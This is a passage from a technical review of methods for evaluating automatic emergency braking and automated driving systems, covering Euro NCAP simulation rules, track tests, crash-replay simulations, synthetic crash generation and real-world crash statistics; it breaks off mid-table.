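If both have a good ISO score, only simulation A meets the criteria, although their timing differs by just 0.02 s and both are well within the 0.2 s timing limit. When the car hits the target, braking 0.1 s earlier at 8 m/s² lowers the impact speed by at least 0.8 m/s, so a simulation would exceed the 1 m/s limit on impact speed before it reached the timing limit.

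An accepted model can also give a wrong prediction, as simulation A shows. It predicted orange, but the measured 22.9 km/h is above the 22 km/h limit for confirming that colour, so the prediction fails unless two further runs come out at 22 km/h or less. The model still counts as accurate because it is allowed an error of 1 m/s (3.6 km/h), whereas the tolerance for the colour is only 2 km/h.

If both the real and the simulated car stop in time, both impact speeds are zero and only the other limits matter. At 60 km/h, braking 0.06 s earlier leaves the car 1 m further from the target, so the distance limit is also stricter than the timing limit. Crossing targets have no distance limit, so a simulated car that stops for a cyclist can brake up to 0.25 s earlier than the real one and still be within the limits.

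In the extended range, only the ISO score applies, apart from random colour checks. A simulated car that started braking half a second too early could therefore meet the ISO criteria if its braking curve had the right shape. The colour checks might not catch this, because they cover only two extended-range cells per scenario.

### What the qualification cases leave out

The manufacturer does not have to qualify its model on each scenario that it simulates. For each group, Euro NCAP names a scenario that stands in for the others:

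| Group | Qualification case | Also simulated with the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Target ahead or oncoming | Stationary car, approached at 10–50 km/h | Cyclist or pedestrian ahead, motorcycle ahead, moving or braking car, head-on |
| Car turning | Oncoming car | Turning across the path of a cyclist, pedestrian or motorcycle |
| Target crossing | Adult pedestrian from the near side | Crossing cyclists, cars and motorcycles |

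A crossing pedestrian is a poor substitute for a crossing cyclist because the cyclist appears farther to the side. The near-side adult pedestrian walks at 5 km/h and the near-side cyclist rides at 15 km/h, so from a car travelling at 20 km/h, the pedestrian appears 14° to the side and the cyclist 37°. A model could reproduce the pedestrian test accurately even with the wrong width for the sensors' field of view, because that error would matter only for the cyclist.

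The random checks include cyclists, but Euro NCAP pools the cyclist checks with those for other crossings. If a manufacturer simulated every crossing scenario, the laboratory would make 59 checks in that group, 15 of them with a cyclist. At least 45 of the 59 must meet the criteria, so 14 of the 15 cyclist checks could fail and the model would still be acceptable if all the others passed. A separate 75% requirement for each type of road user would prevent this without adding any runs.

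The head-on tests take the model furthest beyond the conditions in which it was qualified. Their closing speeds reach 200 km/h, but the qualification case for that group is a stationary car approached at no more than 50 km/h. The random checks do not cover head-on tests either, because the laboratory does not normally stage them.

The rules include no qualification case for cut-ins. This does little harm to the rating, because laboratories stage both car cut-ins with every car. But it means the rules provide no basis for trusting simulations of the many cut-ins that laboratories don't stage, which have other gaps and sideways speeds.

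If a model fails the criteria, Euro NCAP treats the manufacturer's predictions for that group as claims without evidence. The manufacturer keeps the full score if the checks confirm those predictions, but loses some partial credit if they are wrong. The rules therefore reward an accurate model only modestly.

### Emergency braking compared with cruise control

Rating programmes seldom compare different systems in the same car. Cellina and colleagues made this comparison in March 2026 at a proving ground in Lelystad, in the Netherlands. Their two cars approached a stationary target 40 times with only automatic emergency braking (AEB) active and 56 times with adaptive cruise control (ACC). In another 27 runs, a car ahead changed lane and revealed the target.

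Test drivers, rather than robots, controlled the car. In the AEB tests, the driver had to hold the speed manually until the car braked, while in the ACC tests the car held its own speed. A cone marked the last point at which the driver could swerve safely. If the car had not reacted by that point, the driver swerved, so no car hit the target, and the researchers counted a failure.

ACC succeeded in almost every standard run between 40 and 120 km/h, with some failures from 80 km/h upwards. AEB succeeded in every run below 40 km/h but less often at higher speeds. ACC began braking gently at widely varying distances, sometimes at a time to collision (TTC) above 3.6 s, and braked hard only when the TTC was around 1 s. AEB started later and went almost straight to hard braking, typically about a second after the warning sound.

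The experiment was too small to measure how speed affects AEB. In 20 runs at up to 70 km/h, AEB failed four times. The researchers estimated that each extra 1 km/h raises the odds of failure by 3.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 5.9% decrease to a 14.7% increase. At that rate, an extra 20 km/h roughly doubles the odds, but the interval for that increase runs from a third of the original odds to about 15 times those odds.

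A steady approach speed seemed to matter more. Cellina and colleagues measured the standard deviation of the car's speed between 100 m and 20 m before the target, as a percentage of its average speed. This averaged 2.8% in seven successful AEB runs and 16.3% in five failed ones, a statistically significant difference. At an average speed of 60 km/h, these are standard deviations of about 2 km/h and 10 km/h.

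A Euro NCAP laboratory would discard runs driven as unevenly as those in which AEB failed, since the car may exceed its set speed by no more than 1 km/h. If uneven driving does make AEB less reliable, the standard tests miss a weakness that ordinary drivers would often expose. The robustness layer in which a test driver controls the accelerator would reveal part of it. However, Cellina and colleagues found only an association in a small sample. The failures could also have caused the uneven driving, because a driver who senses that the car is not going to brake may ease off before swerving.

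The results suggest that a car that brakes early and gently can prevent many of the emergencies in which AEB has little time to act. The Fuzzy Safety Model is based on the same idea. The results are not a reason to rely on ACC, though, because they cover only two cars and ACC helps only when it is switched on.

### A test protocol weighted by real crashes

Most programmes choose scenarios largely by how often they occur. Di Lillo, Triscari and colleagues (2024), from the insurer Swiss Re and Stanford University, also weighted them by severity in *Performance assessment of ADAS in a representative subset of critical traffic situations*. They tested 12 production cars and one prototype over eight months on a track in Germany. Their protocol had 224 possible tests, generally at higher speeds than Euro NCAP used at the time. In one scenario, the car drove at 55–125 km/h behind a target moving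 at 20 km/h, a closing speed of up to 105 km/h. The closing speed in Euro NCAP's equivalent test still does not exceed 60 km/h.

The testers started each scenario at its lowest speed and raised it in steps of 10 km/h until AEB did not respond at all. If a car failed to respond in daylight, they recorded the night test as a failure without running it. This saved time and equipment, but it assumes that no system does better in the dark.

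For each car, the researchers estimated the share of collisions that its AEB would prevent:

frequency score = 1 − (collisions with AEB ÷ collisions without AEB)

They averaged the scores across scenarios separately for Europe and the United States, giving more weight to scenarios that matter more in real crashes. They published only comparisons between cars, so if one car prevented 30 of 100 collisions and another prevented 20, readers would learn that the first scored 50% higher but not how many collisions either car prevented.

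In the European car-to-car scenarios, the prototype's score was 13% higher than that of the best production car, which scored about 17 times as high as two of the others. One car prevented no collisions in these scenarios, and two prevented none in the scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists.

The ranking depended as much on the weights as on the cars. With European weights for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, car 9 ranked second and car 4 ranked eighth, and car 9's score was about three times as high. With American weights, they swapped places, and car 4's score was almost three times as high as car 9's. Buyers in Europe and the United States could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same tests, which supports weighting results by local crashes.

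The prototype led every ranking by number of collisions prevented. It used only lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Luminar, a lidar manufacturer, paid for the study, but Di Lillo and colleagues state that the company took no part in the design, analysis or writing. The prototype was not yet on sale, and they caution that strong track results do not guarantee comfortable driving on real roads. The tests did not include situations in which a car should not brake, so a system that brakes readily for anything ahead would do well in them.

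### Measuring realism

Di Lillo and colleagues also tried to measure how realistic their staged encounters were. They took a model trained on large amounts of recorded driving to predict how road users move. They then calculated how far the model's internal values would have to shift from their trained settings to reproduce each encounter, including the tested car's response. A small shift means that the movements resemble recorded driving.

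The encounters scored 0.0024 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0012. In earlier experiments, scores above about 0.01 had indicated largely unrealistic movements. People who reviewed a small sample also found the encounters plausible.

The measure replaces opinion with a number that others can check, but it covers only movement. A dummy bicycle with a rigid rider could score well even if its radar reflection were wrong. The score also does not measure how common an encounter is, which has to be estimated from crash records. Recorded driving contains few crashes, so the model had little data on the behaviour that matters most, such as a driver pulling out without looking.

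### A vehicle that avoids the test

Tests of driver assistance put a car on a collision course and measure how it avoids the crash. An automated driving system (ADS) chooses its own speed and path, so it may never get onto that course. Waymo's engineers ran into this problem when they put their robotaxi through some of the hardest available tests from Euro NCAP and NHTSA. In *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues describe what happened and how they changed the tests.

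In Euro NCAP's hidden-cyclist test, two parked vehicles are supposed to conceal the dummy. The robotaxi's sensors detected it over, between and underneath the vehicles, and the car slowed down before the cyclist appeared. In the test with a child running out, the dummy needs a run-up to reach its speed, so the car detected it before it had moved behind the parked cars.

The engineers made several changes to create the intended encounters:

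| Test | What prevented the encounter | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Child running out | The car saw the dummy before it was hidden | Two more vehicles, with objects underneath to block the view |
| Hidden cyclist | The car saw over, under and between the parked vehicles | A taller vehicle, with objects underneath |
| Both | The car slowed for parked cars or a nearby junction | Edited map; for the child test, covered road signs |
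| Car ahead changes lane and reveals a stationary car | The car saw over the vehicle ahead | A larger vehicle ahead |
| Cut-in | The encounter was too easy | Gap reduced from 7.5 m to 3 m |

The robotaxi avoided the target in every run, with and without the changes. Schnelle and colleagues conclude that existing tests for driver assistance cannot be applied to an ADS without changes, and they question whether adapting them is useful. All of them worked for Waymo, which has an interest in how regulators and rating programmes test its vehicles, but the difficulty they describe would exist even if their results were wrong. In Euro NCAP's turning tests, for instance, a robot has to steer the car along a prescribed curve, and an ADS made to follow that curve is no longer doing its own driving.

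Schnelle and colleagues call some of the robotaxi's slowing on the track "spurious", because the test road had no marking between the driving lane and the parked cars, and the system could not determine whether those cars were parked or waiting in traffic. On a real street, markings and other clues would usually make this clear. The robotaxi also slowed because it had detected a cyclist, which is what one would want on the road.

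The changes therefore raise the question of what an ADS test should measure. In the earlier parked-car example, the car could stop for the cyclist from about 34 km/h, so an ADS that passes the parked cars at 30 km/h is safe there even if its emergency braking is no better than that of other vehicles. Editing its map to make it drive at 50 km/h removes the slower driving that would have protected the cyclist, and the test then measures how well the ADS avoids a collision without that protection.

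Testers still have a reason to force the encounter, because a real street may hide a cyclist better than two parked cars on a track do, for example behind a row of lorries, and a regulator needs to know how the vehicle responds when surprised. Testers could first run the standard test and record whether the vehicle collides at the speed it chooses, then add obstructions until it is surprised and report what they added. Waymo's engineers worked in roughly this order. But if testers make different changes for each vehicle, they can no longer compare the results directly, as a consumer rating requires.

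If the only requirement were to avoid a collision, an ADS that crawled past every parked car would pass. Tests would also need to limit unnecessary slowing, just as the European Commission's tests already limit violent braking.

Testers can also design scenarios that adapt to the vehicle's behaviour. Liu and colleagues defined their cut-ins only by gap and speed difference, so the target can start its lane change when those two values are right, even if the vehicle being tested has slowed down. Autoware, which they tested in simulation and on the track at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, passed only six of their 14 scenarios. Waymo's perfect result came from different tests, so the two results do not measure the difference in performance between the systems. Autoware's failures show that staged tests designed for automated vehicles can still find serious faults in a weaker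 system, even if the driver-assistance tests are too easy for a strong one.

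## Replaying real and artificial crashes in simulation

Counterfactual simulation reruns a recorded crash or near-crash on a computer, with one road user replaced by a different driver or system. Researchers use it to estimate, before a system goes on sale, how many crashes the system would prevent. They can replay hundreds of crashes, including some at speeds too dangerous for a test track. Solin and Olleja's team used the method to evaluate reference drivers in cut-ins, and it works the same way for a braking system or an automated driving system (ADS).

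### One cut-in, replayed

Suppose a car travelling at 108 km/h hits a car that has moved into its lane at 72 km/h. A replay takes four steps:

1. **Reconstruct the paths.** Investigators estimate where each car was, and how fast it was going, during roughly the last five seconds. Here, the gap was 20 m when the slower car crossed the lane marking. The driver behind braked at 6 m/s², starting 1.4 s later, and hit the slower car at a closing speed of 19 km/h.
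2. **Remove the driver's response.** Engineers find the moment when the driver began to brake, delete everything the driver did after it, and let the car continue at a constant speed.
3. **Insert the system.** The system's software, or a simplified model of it, controls the faster car. The slower car repeats its recorded movement.
4. **Rerun the encounter and compare the outcomes.**

The table shows the result for two invented systems that brake as hard as the driver did but start at different times:

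| Who brakes | Braking starts | Gap at that moment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | Impact at 36 km/h |
| Recorded driver | After 1.4 s | 6 m | Impact at 19 km/h |
| System A | After 0.5 s | 15 m | No collision, 6.7 m to spare |
| System B | After 1.2 s | 8 m | Impact at 7 km/h |

System A prevents the crash and system B makes it milder. After replaying many crashes, researchers report the share the system avoided. For the others, they estimate the change in injury risk, often from Delta-v, the change in a car's speed during the impact. If two cars of equal weight collide and do not bounce apart, the Delta-v of each is about half the closing speed, so system B lowers it from about 10 km/h to 4 km/h.

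The second step is harder than it looks, as Olleja explains in *Towards More Reliable Pre-Crash Virtual Safety Assessment* (2024). If engineers delete the driver's actions from too early a point, the simulated encounter departs from what happened. If they start too late, some of the driver's braking remains and the system gets credit for it. With driver assistance, the driver is still in the car, so simulating a collision warning also requires a model of how people respond to warnings.

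### Waymo's fatal crashes

Waymo applied the method to its own robotaxi software. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened over ten years in Chandler, Arizona, in conditions where the robotaxis operate. The software replaced the initiator, the road user whose action set off the crash, in some simulations and the responder, who had to deal with it, in others. There were 91 simulations, which implies that the software took both roles in at least 19 of the crashes.

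| Role of the simulated robotaxi | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

In the three responder cases without any improvement, another vehicle hit the robotaxi from behind.

The simulated robotaxi's perfect score as initiator is weak evidence of how it handles an emergency. In an example from Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), the human initiator was speeding and ran a red light, and the robotaxi avoided the crash by doing neither. Any system that reliably obeys speed limits and signals would prevent many fatal crashes this way, which is a real benefit.

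The responder result is the better test of that. With 39 simulations, the 95% confidence interval for the share avoided is about 67–91%. Scanlon and colleagues all worked for Waymo, so the company chose the cases, reconstructed them and supplied the software. Replaying human crashes also cannot reveal new kinds of crash the robotaxi might cause where a human driver would have had no trouble. The replay estimates how many deaths in human crashes the system could prevent, and a full safety estimate would have to subtract any new deaths it causes.

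### Combining replays with track tests

A simulated system may perform better than the real one. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2020) proposes correcting for this with Bayesian inference, a method for updating an estimate with new observations. The first estimate comes from simulated replays of German crashes between cars and pedestrians or cyclists. The new observations come from track tests of a prototype that brakes and steers automatically, built in PROSPECT, the EU project behind the cyclist use cases.

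As an invented example, suppose a system avoids 80 of 100 replayed crashes but only five of ten collisions on the track. If the researchers decide that the replays deserve as much weight as 20 track tests, the combined estimate is:

(16 + 5) ÷ (20 + 10) = 70%

If the researchers give each replay the same weight as a track test, the estimate is 85 ÷ 110 = 77%. They have to justify this choice, because a large set of simulations can outweigh the few physical tests that show how the real system behaves. The track tests also need to resemble the replayed crashes, or a low score may only mean that the laboratory picked hard cases.

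In *Assessment of the PROSPECT safety systems including socio-economic evaluation*, Kovaceva, Bálint and colleagues extended the method to estimate lives saved, injuries prevented and the resulting monetary benefit for society.

Simulations can also show which part of a system prevents the crashes. Kovaceva's *Safety performance assessment of new AEB and AES for car-to-VRU collisions* found that automatic emergency braking (AEB) alone prevented most urban crashes in which a pedestrian or cyclist crossed the car's path. Adding automatic emergency steering (AES) prevented less than 1% more. Steering helped when the person came into view too late for braking and the car had room to swerve within its lane.

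The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulation Study Revealed That Crash Frequency was Reduced* (2025) summarises a German simulation of urban intersections in which AEB reduced crashes between cars and cyclists by up to 88.43% in one scenario and 93.92% in another. Results this good are a reason to question the simulation as well as to be hopeful about the system. The figures are best cases, and a simulation of two scenarios is too limited to justify two decimal places. In Sui's replays of Chinese two-wheeler crashes, AEB prevented fewer than half.

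### Road users who never react

In the basic method, the other road user follows the recorded path whatever the system does. A cyclist who sped up to escape a car that was not slowing will speed up in the replay, even if the simulated car is already braking. A driver who cut in and then braked in alarm will brake again, even if the car behind has left more room. This error can make the system appear safer or less safe than it is.

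Replaying recorded paths is a particular problem for the car behind, because its path doesn't change when the car ahead brakes differently. In the cut-in example, system A brakes 0.9 s earlier than the recorded driver. If a third car was following closely, its recorded path may now run through the braking car, and the simulation has to either treat this as a collision or ignore it.

Waymo's engineers partly solved the related problem of working out what would have happened if a test driver had not taken over from the automated vehicle. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), they first simulated the vehicle continuing by itself, with the software version it was running at the time. If its simulated positions overlapped with another road user's recorded positions, they also simulated that road user's response.

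This keeps most of the recording intact and replaces a person's recorded behaviour only when it has become impossible. However, the result depends on a model of the other driver. If the modelled driver is too alert, the simulation will miss crashes that the automated vehicle would have caused by braking hard.

### Errors in the reconstruction

A replay also repeats any mistakes in the reconstruction. Suppose the damage in the example gives a reliable impact speed of 19 km/h, but nobody knows whether the slower car braked after it moved over. If it kept its speed, the driver behind started braking after 1.4 s. If it braked at 2 m/s² from the moment it crossed the marking, the driver behind must have started braking after about 0.7 s to hit it at the same 19 km/h.

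| Who brakes | Impact if the slower car kept its speed | Impact if the slower car braked at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded driver | 19 km/h | 19 km/h |
| System A | None | 6 km/h |
| System B | 7 km/h | 36 km/h |

The same damage could therefore result from two sequences of events. System B makes the crash much milder in one and nearly doubles the impact speed in the other. In a real case, skid marks or a witness might show which one occurred, but investigators do not always have such evidence.

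Event data recorders, which store a car's speed before a crash, would remove much of this uncertainty. But in *Generation and Validation of Representative Pre-Crash Scenarios* (doctoral thesis, Chalmers, 2026), Wu found usable recordings from both cars in only 113 of 1,125 rear-end crashes in the US database CISS. Most recorders also store speeds too infrequently to capture rapid changes.

### Systems that never reach the recorded position

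A crash database usually covers only about the last five seconds before a crash. Olleja gives the example of adding adaptive cruise control (ACC) to a simulation of such a recording. The car may already be going too fast and following too closely when the recording begins, but ACC might have slowed it well before then. The simulation then tests how ACC handles a situation it might have avoided.

If researchers instead start the replay earlier, the critical encounter may not happen. Bi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, took a cut-in from the German highD recordings and let Baidu's Apollo program drive the car behind. When the cut-in began, the gap was 7 m in the recording but about 36 m in the simulation. At 100 km/h, a car covers 7 m in a quarter of a second and 36 m in 1.3 s, so Apollo never faced the encounter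 that the researchers had chosen for being critical.

Bi and colleagues attribute the larger gap to Apollo detecting the other car and slowing down. This probably accounts for only part of it, because they measured the 36 m gap at the start of the manoeuvre, when Apollo had little to react to. The cut-in began 49 s into the simulation, and driving just 0.6 m/s (2 km/h) more slowly than the recorded driver until then would add the extra 29 m. Apollo also stayed at least 120 m behind the car ahead in a third scenario, which suggests that it generally kept far back in this set-up.

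A large gap makes a system safer if it can keep that gap in real traffic, but other drivers might fill it. They often cut in close ahead of Waymo's cautious cars, so a car that hangs back can still meet close cut-ins, but at a different moment from the one in the recording.

One remedy is to start the lane change when the gap reaches 7 m instead of at a fixed time, which Liu and colleagues' cut-in tests allow. Researchers should report this result separately from that of the unmodified replay, as with the track tests that Waymo's engineers changed.

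### Crashes made from near-crashes and everyday driving

Even a large crash database contains few detailed reconstructions of any one type of crash, and most of those crashes are severe. There are far more recordings of ordinary driving, so researchers have tried to create artificial crashes from them by removing the driver's response, as in step 2 above.

Olleja and two colleagues tested this with 211 rear-end near-crashes from the US study SHRP2 and with everyday motorway driving from highD. In each case, the car ahead had braked harder than 2 m/s². They replaced the driver behind with one who did nothing, as if asleep, and compared the resulting crashes with real ones from the German database GIDAS.

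The artificial crashes were much milder than the real ones, which had far larger speed differences and harder braking by the car ahead. When the researchers added automatic emergency braking (AEB) to both sets, it prevented a larger share of the artificial crashes, so a manufacturer using them would overestimate how well its system works. The crashes made from near-crashes left about as little time to react as the real ones, but those made from everyday driving left considerably more.

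A short calculation shows why mild braking produces mild crashes. If two cars travel at the same speed and the one ahead brakes steadily while the other does not respond, then until the car ahead stops:

time until impact = √(2 × gap ÷ braking)

closing speed at impact = √(2 × gap × braking)

With a gap of 30 m and braking of 2 m/s², the cars collide after 5.5 s at a closing speed of 39 km/h. With braking of 6 m/s², they collide after 3.2 s at 68 km/h. Drivers on an ordinary motorway seldom brake at 6 m/s², so recordings of them contain few starting points for simulating a severe crash.

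The method also leaves out an entire type of crash. In more than half of the German cases, the car ahead was stationary or much slower and did not brake before the other car hit it. Drone recordings like highD mostly show cars following one another at similar speeds. A drone would have to be hovering over exactly the right place to record the typical case, in which a car reaches the end of a traffic jam.

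A sleeping driver is nearly the worst case, so a more realistic driver would widen the difference. Olleja cites research in which crashes caused by drivers who looked away had about half the Delta-v of those with unresponsive drivers. Olleja again concludes in the 2026 thesis that such crashes can distort estimates of a system's benefit.

Another approach is to simulate ordinary traffic for millions of hours until some of the simulated drivers crash. Their behavior is also based on recordings of everyday driving, so the same doubt applies. Olleja points out that a prominent 2021 study of this kind checked how often its simulated crashes happened, but not how severe they were.

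### Crashes generated from several data sources

Wu, Flannagan and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Generation of Representative Rear-End Crash Scenarios Across the Full Severity Range*, started from real crashes and combined sources with different gaps. SHRP2 covers mild crashes but very few severe ones. CISS requires that a vehicle was towed away, and GIDAS that someone was hurt, so both miss the mild ones. The researchers worked as follows:

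1. They described the speed of the car ahead with up to three straight lines, for example steady speed, then hard braking, then gentle braking. This used 132 recorded crashes from SHRP2 and CISS.
2. They built a simulated driver for the car behind from two existing models. One keeps a distance in normal traffic. The other brakes in response to how fast the car ahead grows in the driver's view, and accounts for glances away from the road.
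3. They combined data on starting speeds, distances and hardest braking, including 861 German reconstructions, and weighted the cases to represent rear-end crashes in the United States.
4. They fitted statistical distributions to these values, drew new combinations from them, and simulated each one.
5. They kept the runs that ended in a crash and weighted them again to match the original distributions.

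Wu and colleagues produced 5,000 artificial crashes, from light contact to severe impacts. Their lead cars behave in more varied ways than those in many earlier studies, which assumed constant braking. In many cases, the lead car had been stationary or moving steadily for up to five seconds. These cases include the type of crash missing from Olleja's experiment.

People can also behave unrealistically in artificial crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares real crashes with those from three programs. In real crashes, the other driver tends to brake harder as the collision approaches. With two of the programs, LD-scene and Strive, the other car mostly kept accelerating into the vehicle under test. The third, CrashSim, reproduced the braking and the stages before it, in which a driver forms an intention and then notices the risk.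 CrashSim's crashes are closer to real ones than those of the other two programs, but that does not show they are close enough.

### Similar enough for the purpose

Wu and colleagues compared their 5,000 crashes with the source data in 61 statistical tests, two of which found a significant difference. At the usual 5% threshold, about three would be significant by chance even if the two sets had the same underlying distributions. But failing to find a difference is weak evidence of similarity, because a test on a small sample can miss a large difference. Tests on very large samples will also detect differences too small to matter.

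Equivalence testing reverses the question by asking whether any difference is small enough to ignore. Wu, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Equivalence Testing and Its Application in Synthetic Pre-Crash Scenario Validation*, describe a version with four steps:

1. Choose the features of a crash that matter for the system, such as Delta-v.
2. Choose how to measure the difference in each feature, and set a tolerance in advance.
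3. Fit a statistical model to each set of crashes and calculate the range that contains the difference with 95% probability. The feature passes only if the whole range lies within the tolerance.
4. Combine the results with a rule that was also set in advance.

The researchers demonstrated the method on the 5,000 generated crashes and 866 reconstructed German ones. They first reweighted the generated set to resemble the injury crashes in the German database. They compared four features, including the no-return time, which is how long before impact the car behind passes the point where even braking at 9 m/s² cannot prevent the collision. The longer this time is, the earlier a system must act.

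In the table, the distribution gap is the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions. For example, if 40% of crashes in one set and 46% in the other have a Delta-v below 10 km/h, the difference at that point is 0.06. Each ratio is the German share divided by the generated share.

| Feature | Measure | 95% range | Tolerance | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-v of the car ahead | Difference in averages | −0.11 to 0.27 m/s | −1 to 1 m/s | Yes |
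| | Distribution gap | 0.01–0.06 | 0–0.05 | No |
| | Ratio of shares at 15 km/h or more | 0.91–1.06 | 0.95–1.05 | No |
| No-return time | Distribution gap | 0–0.06 | 0–0.10 | Yes |
| | Ratio of shares at 1 s or more | 0.68–0.95 | 0.90–1.10 | No |
| Hardest braking, car ahead | Distribution gap | 0.09–0.14 | 0–0.15 | Yes |
| | Ratio of shares that did not brake | 0.81–1.02 | 0.80–1.20 | Yes |
| Hardest braking, car behind | Distribution gap | 0.13–0.22 | 0–0.15 | No |
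| | Ratio of shares that did not brake | 0.75–0.92 | 0.80–1.20 | No |

Only the hardest braking of the car ahead passed the equivalence test on every measure, so the two sets were not equivalent. A conventional test, by contrast, found a significant difference in that braking but none in Delta-v, which had failed the equivalence test.

The researchers chose the tolerances for illustration and made those for Delta-v strict to bring out this conflict, so the overall failure should not count against either set of crashes. Even with better tolerances, a failure would be hard to interpret, because the generated crashes represent the United States and the reconstructed ones Germany. Differences between the countries, errors in the reconstructions and faults in the generated crashes could all contribute.

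Adding more features does not necessarily improve the check, because each one could make a set of crashes fail for a trivial reason. For example, a set of rear-end crashes that is adequate for testing AEB could fail because of a mismatch in how cars move sideways within their lane.

### Weighting differences by their consequences

The 2025 paper left open how to set a tolerance. Wu's 2026 thesis proposes a way to set one when assessing AEB. Its main idea is that a difference matters more where crashes are still dangerous with the system fitted.

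Wu divides the reference crashes into equal groups, or bins, according to the feature in question, and counts how many artificial crashes fall into each. The reference crashes then run again with a model of the AEB system, and the injury risk that remains in each bin determines the bin's weight. Two scores follow:

worst-bin score = the largest value of (relative difference in share × weight)

total score = the sum over all bins of (absolute difference in share × weight)

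A bin with a 2% risk of at least moderate injury has a weight of 1. For such a bin, Wu accepts a relative difference of 10% and an absolute difference of 5 percentage points, so the limits for the two scores are 0.10 and 0.05. The same limits apply to every feature.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose the weight is simply the remaining injury risk divided by 2%, and each bin holds 20% of the reference crashes:

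| Bin | Injury risk with AEB | Weight | Artificial set A | Artificial set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 0.2% | 0.1 | 21% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.25 | 20% | 16% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 2% | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 (most severe) | 6% | 3 | 19% | 20% |
| Worst-bin score | | | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Total score | | | 0.031 | 0.014 |

Set A differs from the reference by only one percentage point in two bins, but it fails because one of those bins contains the most severe crashes. Set B differs by four points and passes because its errors affect crashes that cause almost no injuries. The distribution gap, which is 0.01 for A and 0.04 for B, would rank A above B. The full method also requires the whole 95% range of each score to stay within the limit, so a small sample could still fail. Developers can also use the bins to see which crashes to add.

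However, the result applies to only one system and one purpose. A different AEB system leaves different crashes dangerous, which changes the weights, so a set that passed for one car may need to be checked again for another. The 10% and 5% figures are still judgements, although readers can argue about them more easily than about a limit on the difference between distributions. The weights also require a reference set that is complete enough to replay. Without one, Wu accepts that tolerances have to come from expert opinion, earlier studies or the requirements of the assessment.

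The equivalence test could apply to any type of crash, but Wu limited the generated crashes to rear-end ones without sideways movement because existing data are not reliable enough to model lane changes. Researchers estimating how many cut-in crashes a system would prevent therefore have to use much smaller sets of reconstructions, such as the 48 that Solin replayed.

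## How test results compare with crashes on the road

Tests are only useful if cars that do well in them crash less often in the same situations on the road. This is hard to check for individual models, because most have too few crashes of any one type. Researchers therefore usually compare cars that have a given system with similar cars that lack it. Such a comparison shows whether the system reduces crashes, but not whether cars with higher test scores crash less often.

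### Rear-end crashes

The largest comparison is in *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) by PARTS, a partnership between car manufacturers and NHTSA. Nine manufacturers listed the equipment on 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023, and analysts matched the list to police crash reports from 16 states.

The analysts did not know how far each car had travelled. As a substitute, they counted crashes in which another vehicle ran into the car from behind. A car that travels further has more of these, and its own automatic emergency braking (AEB) should make little difference to them. They compared this number with the crashes in which the car struck the vehicle ahead:

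reduction = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with AEB) ÷ (striking ÷ struck, without AEB)

Suppose 1,000 cars without AEB hit the vehicle ahead, and another 1,000 were hit from behind. If the numbers for cars with AEB are 500 and 1,000, the reduction in crashes into the vehicle ahead is 50%. A statistical model then adjusted the result for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

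| Crashes in which the car struck the vehicle ahead | Reduction with AEB | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| Fatal or serious injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |

PARTS suggests that AEB prevents fewer of the worst crashes because they often involve high speeds or impaired drivers. For all crashes, the reduction with AEB rose from 45.5% for model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% for 2021–2023. AEB was less effective in bad weather and on poor road surfaces.

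The confidence intervals are narrow because the sample is large, but they do not cover errors in the method. AEB brakes hard, so it may cause other vehicles to hit the car from behind more often, which would exaggerate the benefit. Cicchino's *Effects of a Bicyclist Detection System on Police-Reported Bicycle Crashes* reports a 3% increase in crashes where Subaru cars were hit from behind, and cites an earlier study that found a 20% increase. A 3% increase would lower the PARTS estimate from 49% to 48%, and a 20% increase would lower it to 39%.

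This problem did not affect the earlier study, which measured exposure in insured years. That study found 50% fewer striking crashes for cars with AEB and a collision warning, according to *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* (Anowar, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2026). A reduction of about half is credible because the two methods agree closely.

### Crashes avoided and injuries reduced

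AEB can prevent a crash or make it less severe, and the PARTS figures combine the two effects. If AEB lowers the impact speed from 40 km/h to 5 km/h and nobody calls the police, the crash is missing from the records, just as it would be if AEB had prevented it.

Anowar and colleagues studied 2,273 rear-end crashes in Texas from 2023 to 2025, so their data exclude crashes that were avoided. They found no link between forward-looking systems, such as AEB and collision warnings, and injuries to either driver. They take this as a sign that the systems help mainly by preventing crashes. Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall (2025) similarly found no reduction in injuries among Swedish pedestrians and cyclists hit by cars with AEB. They suggest that AEB may have either prevented the crash completely or not braked at all.

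Slowing before impact may reduce injuries despite these two results. AEB probably prevents the easier crashes, so those that remain are harder on average, which could hide the reduction. Still, Euro NCAP gives partial credit to cars that slow down but hit the target, and neither study found a benefit from this on the road.

### Cyclists

There is much less evidence for cyclists. In *Cyclist at 12 o'clock!*, Useche, Faus and Alonso (2024) searched for research on driver assistance and collisions between cars and cyclists and found only 21 suitable studies.

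Cicchino's study is informative because the system it examined, the first two US generations of Subaru's EyeSight, could detect cyclists riding along the road but not those crossing it. Cicchino, who works at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, compared Subarus with and without EyeSight in 16 states from 2014 to 2020. These cars had 856 crashes with cyclists.

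| Cyclist crashes | Change with EyeSight | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
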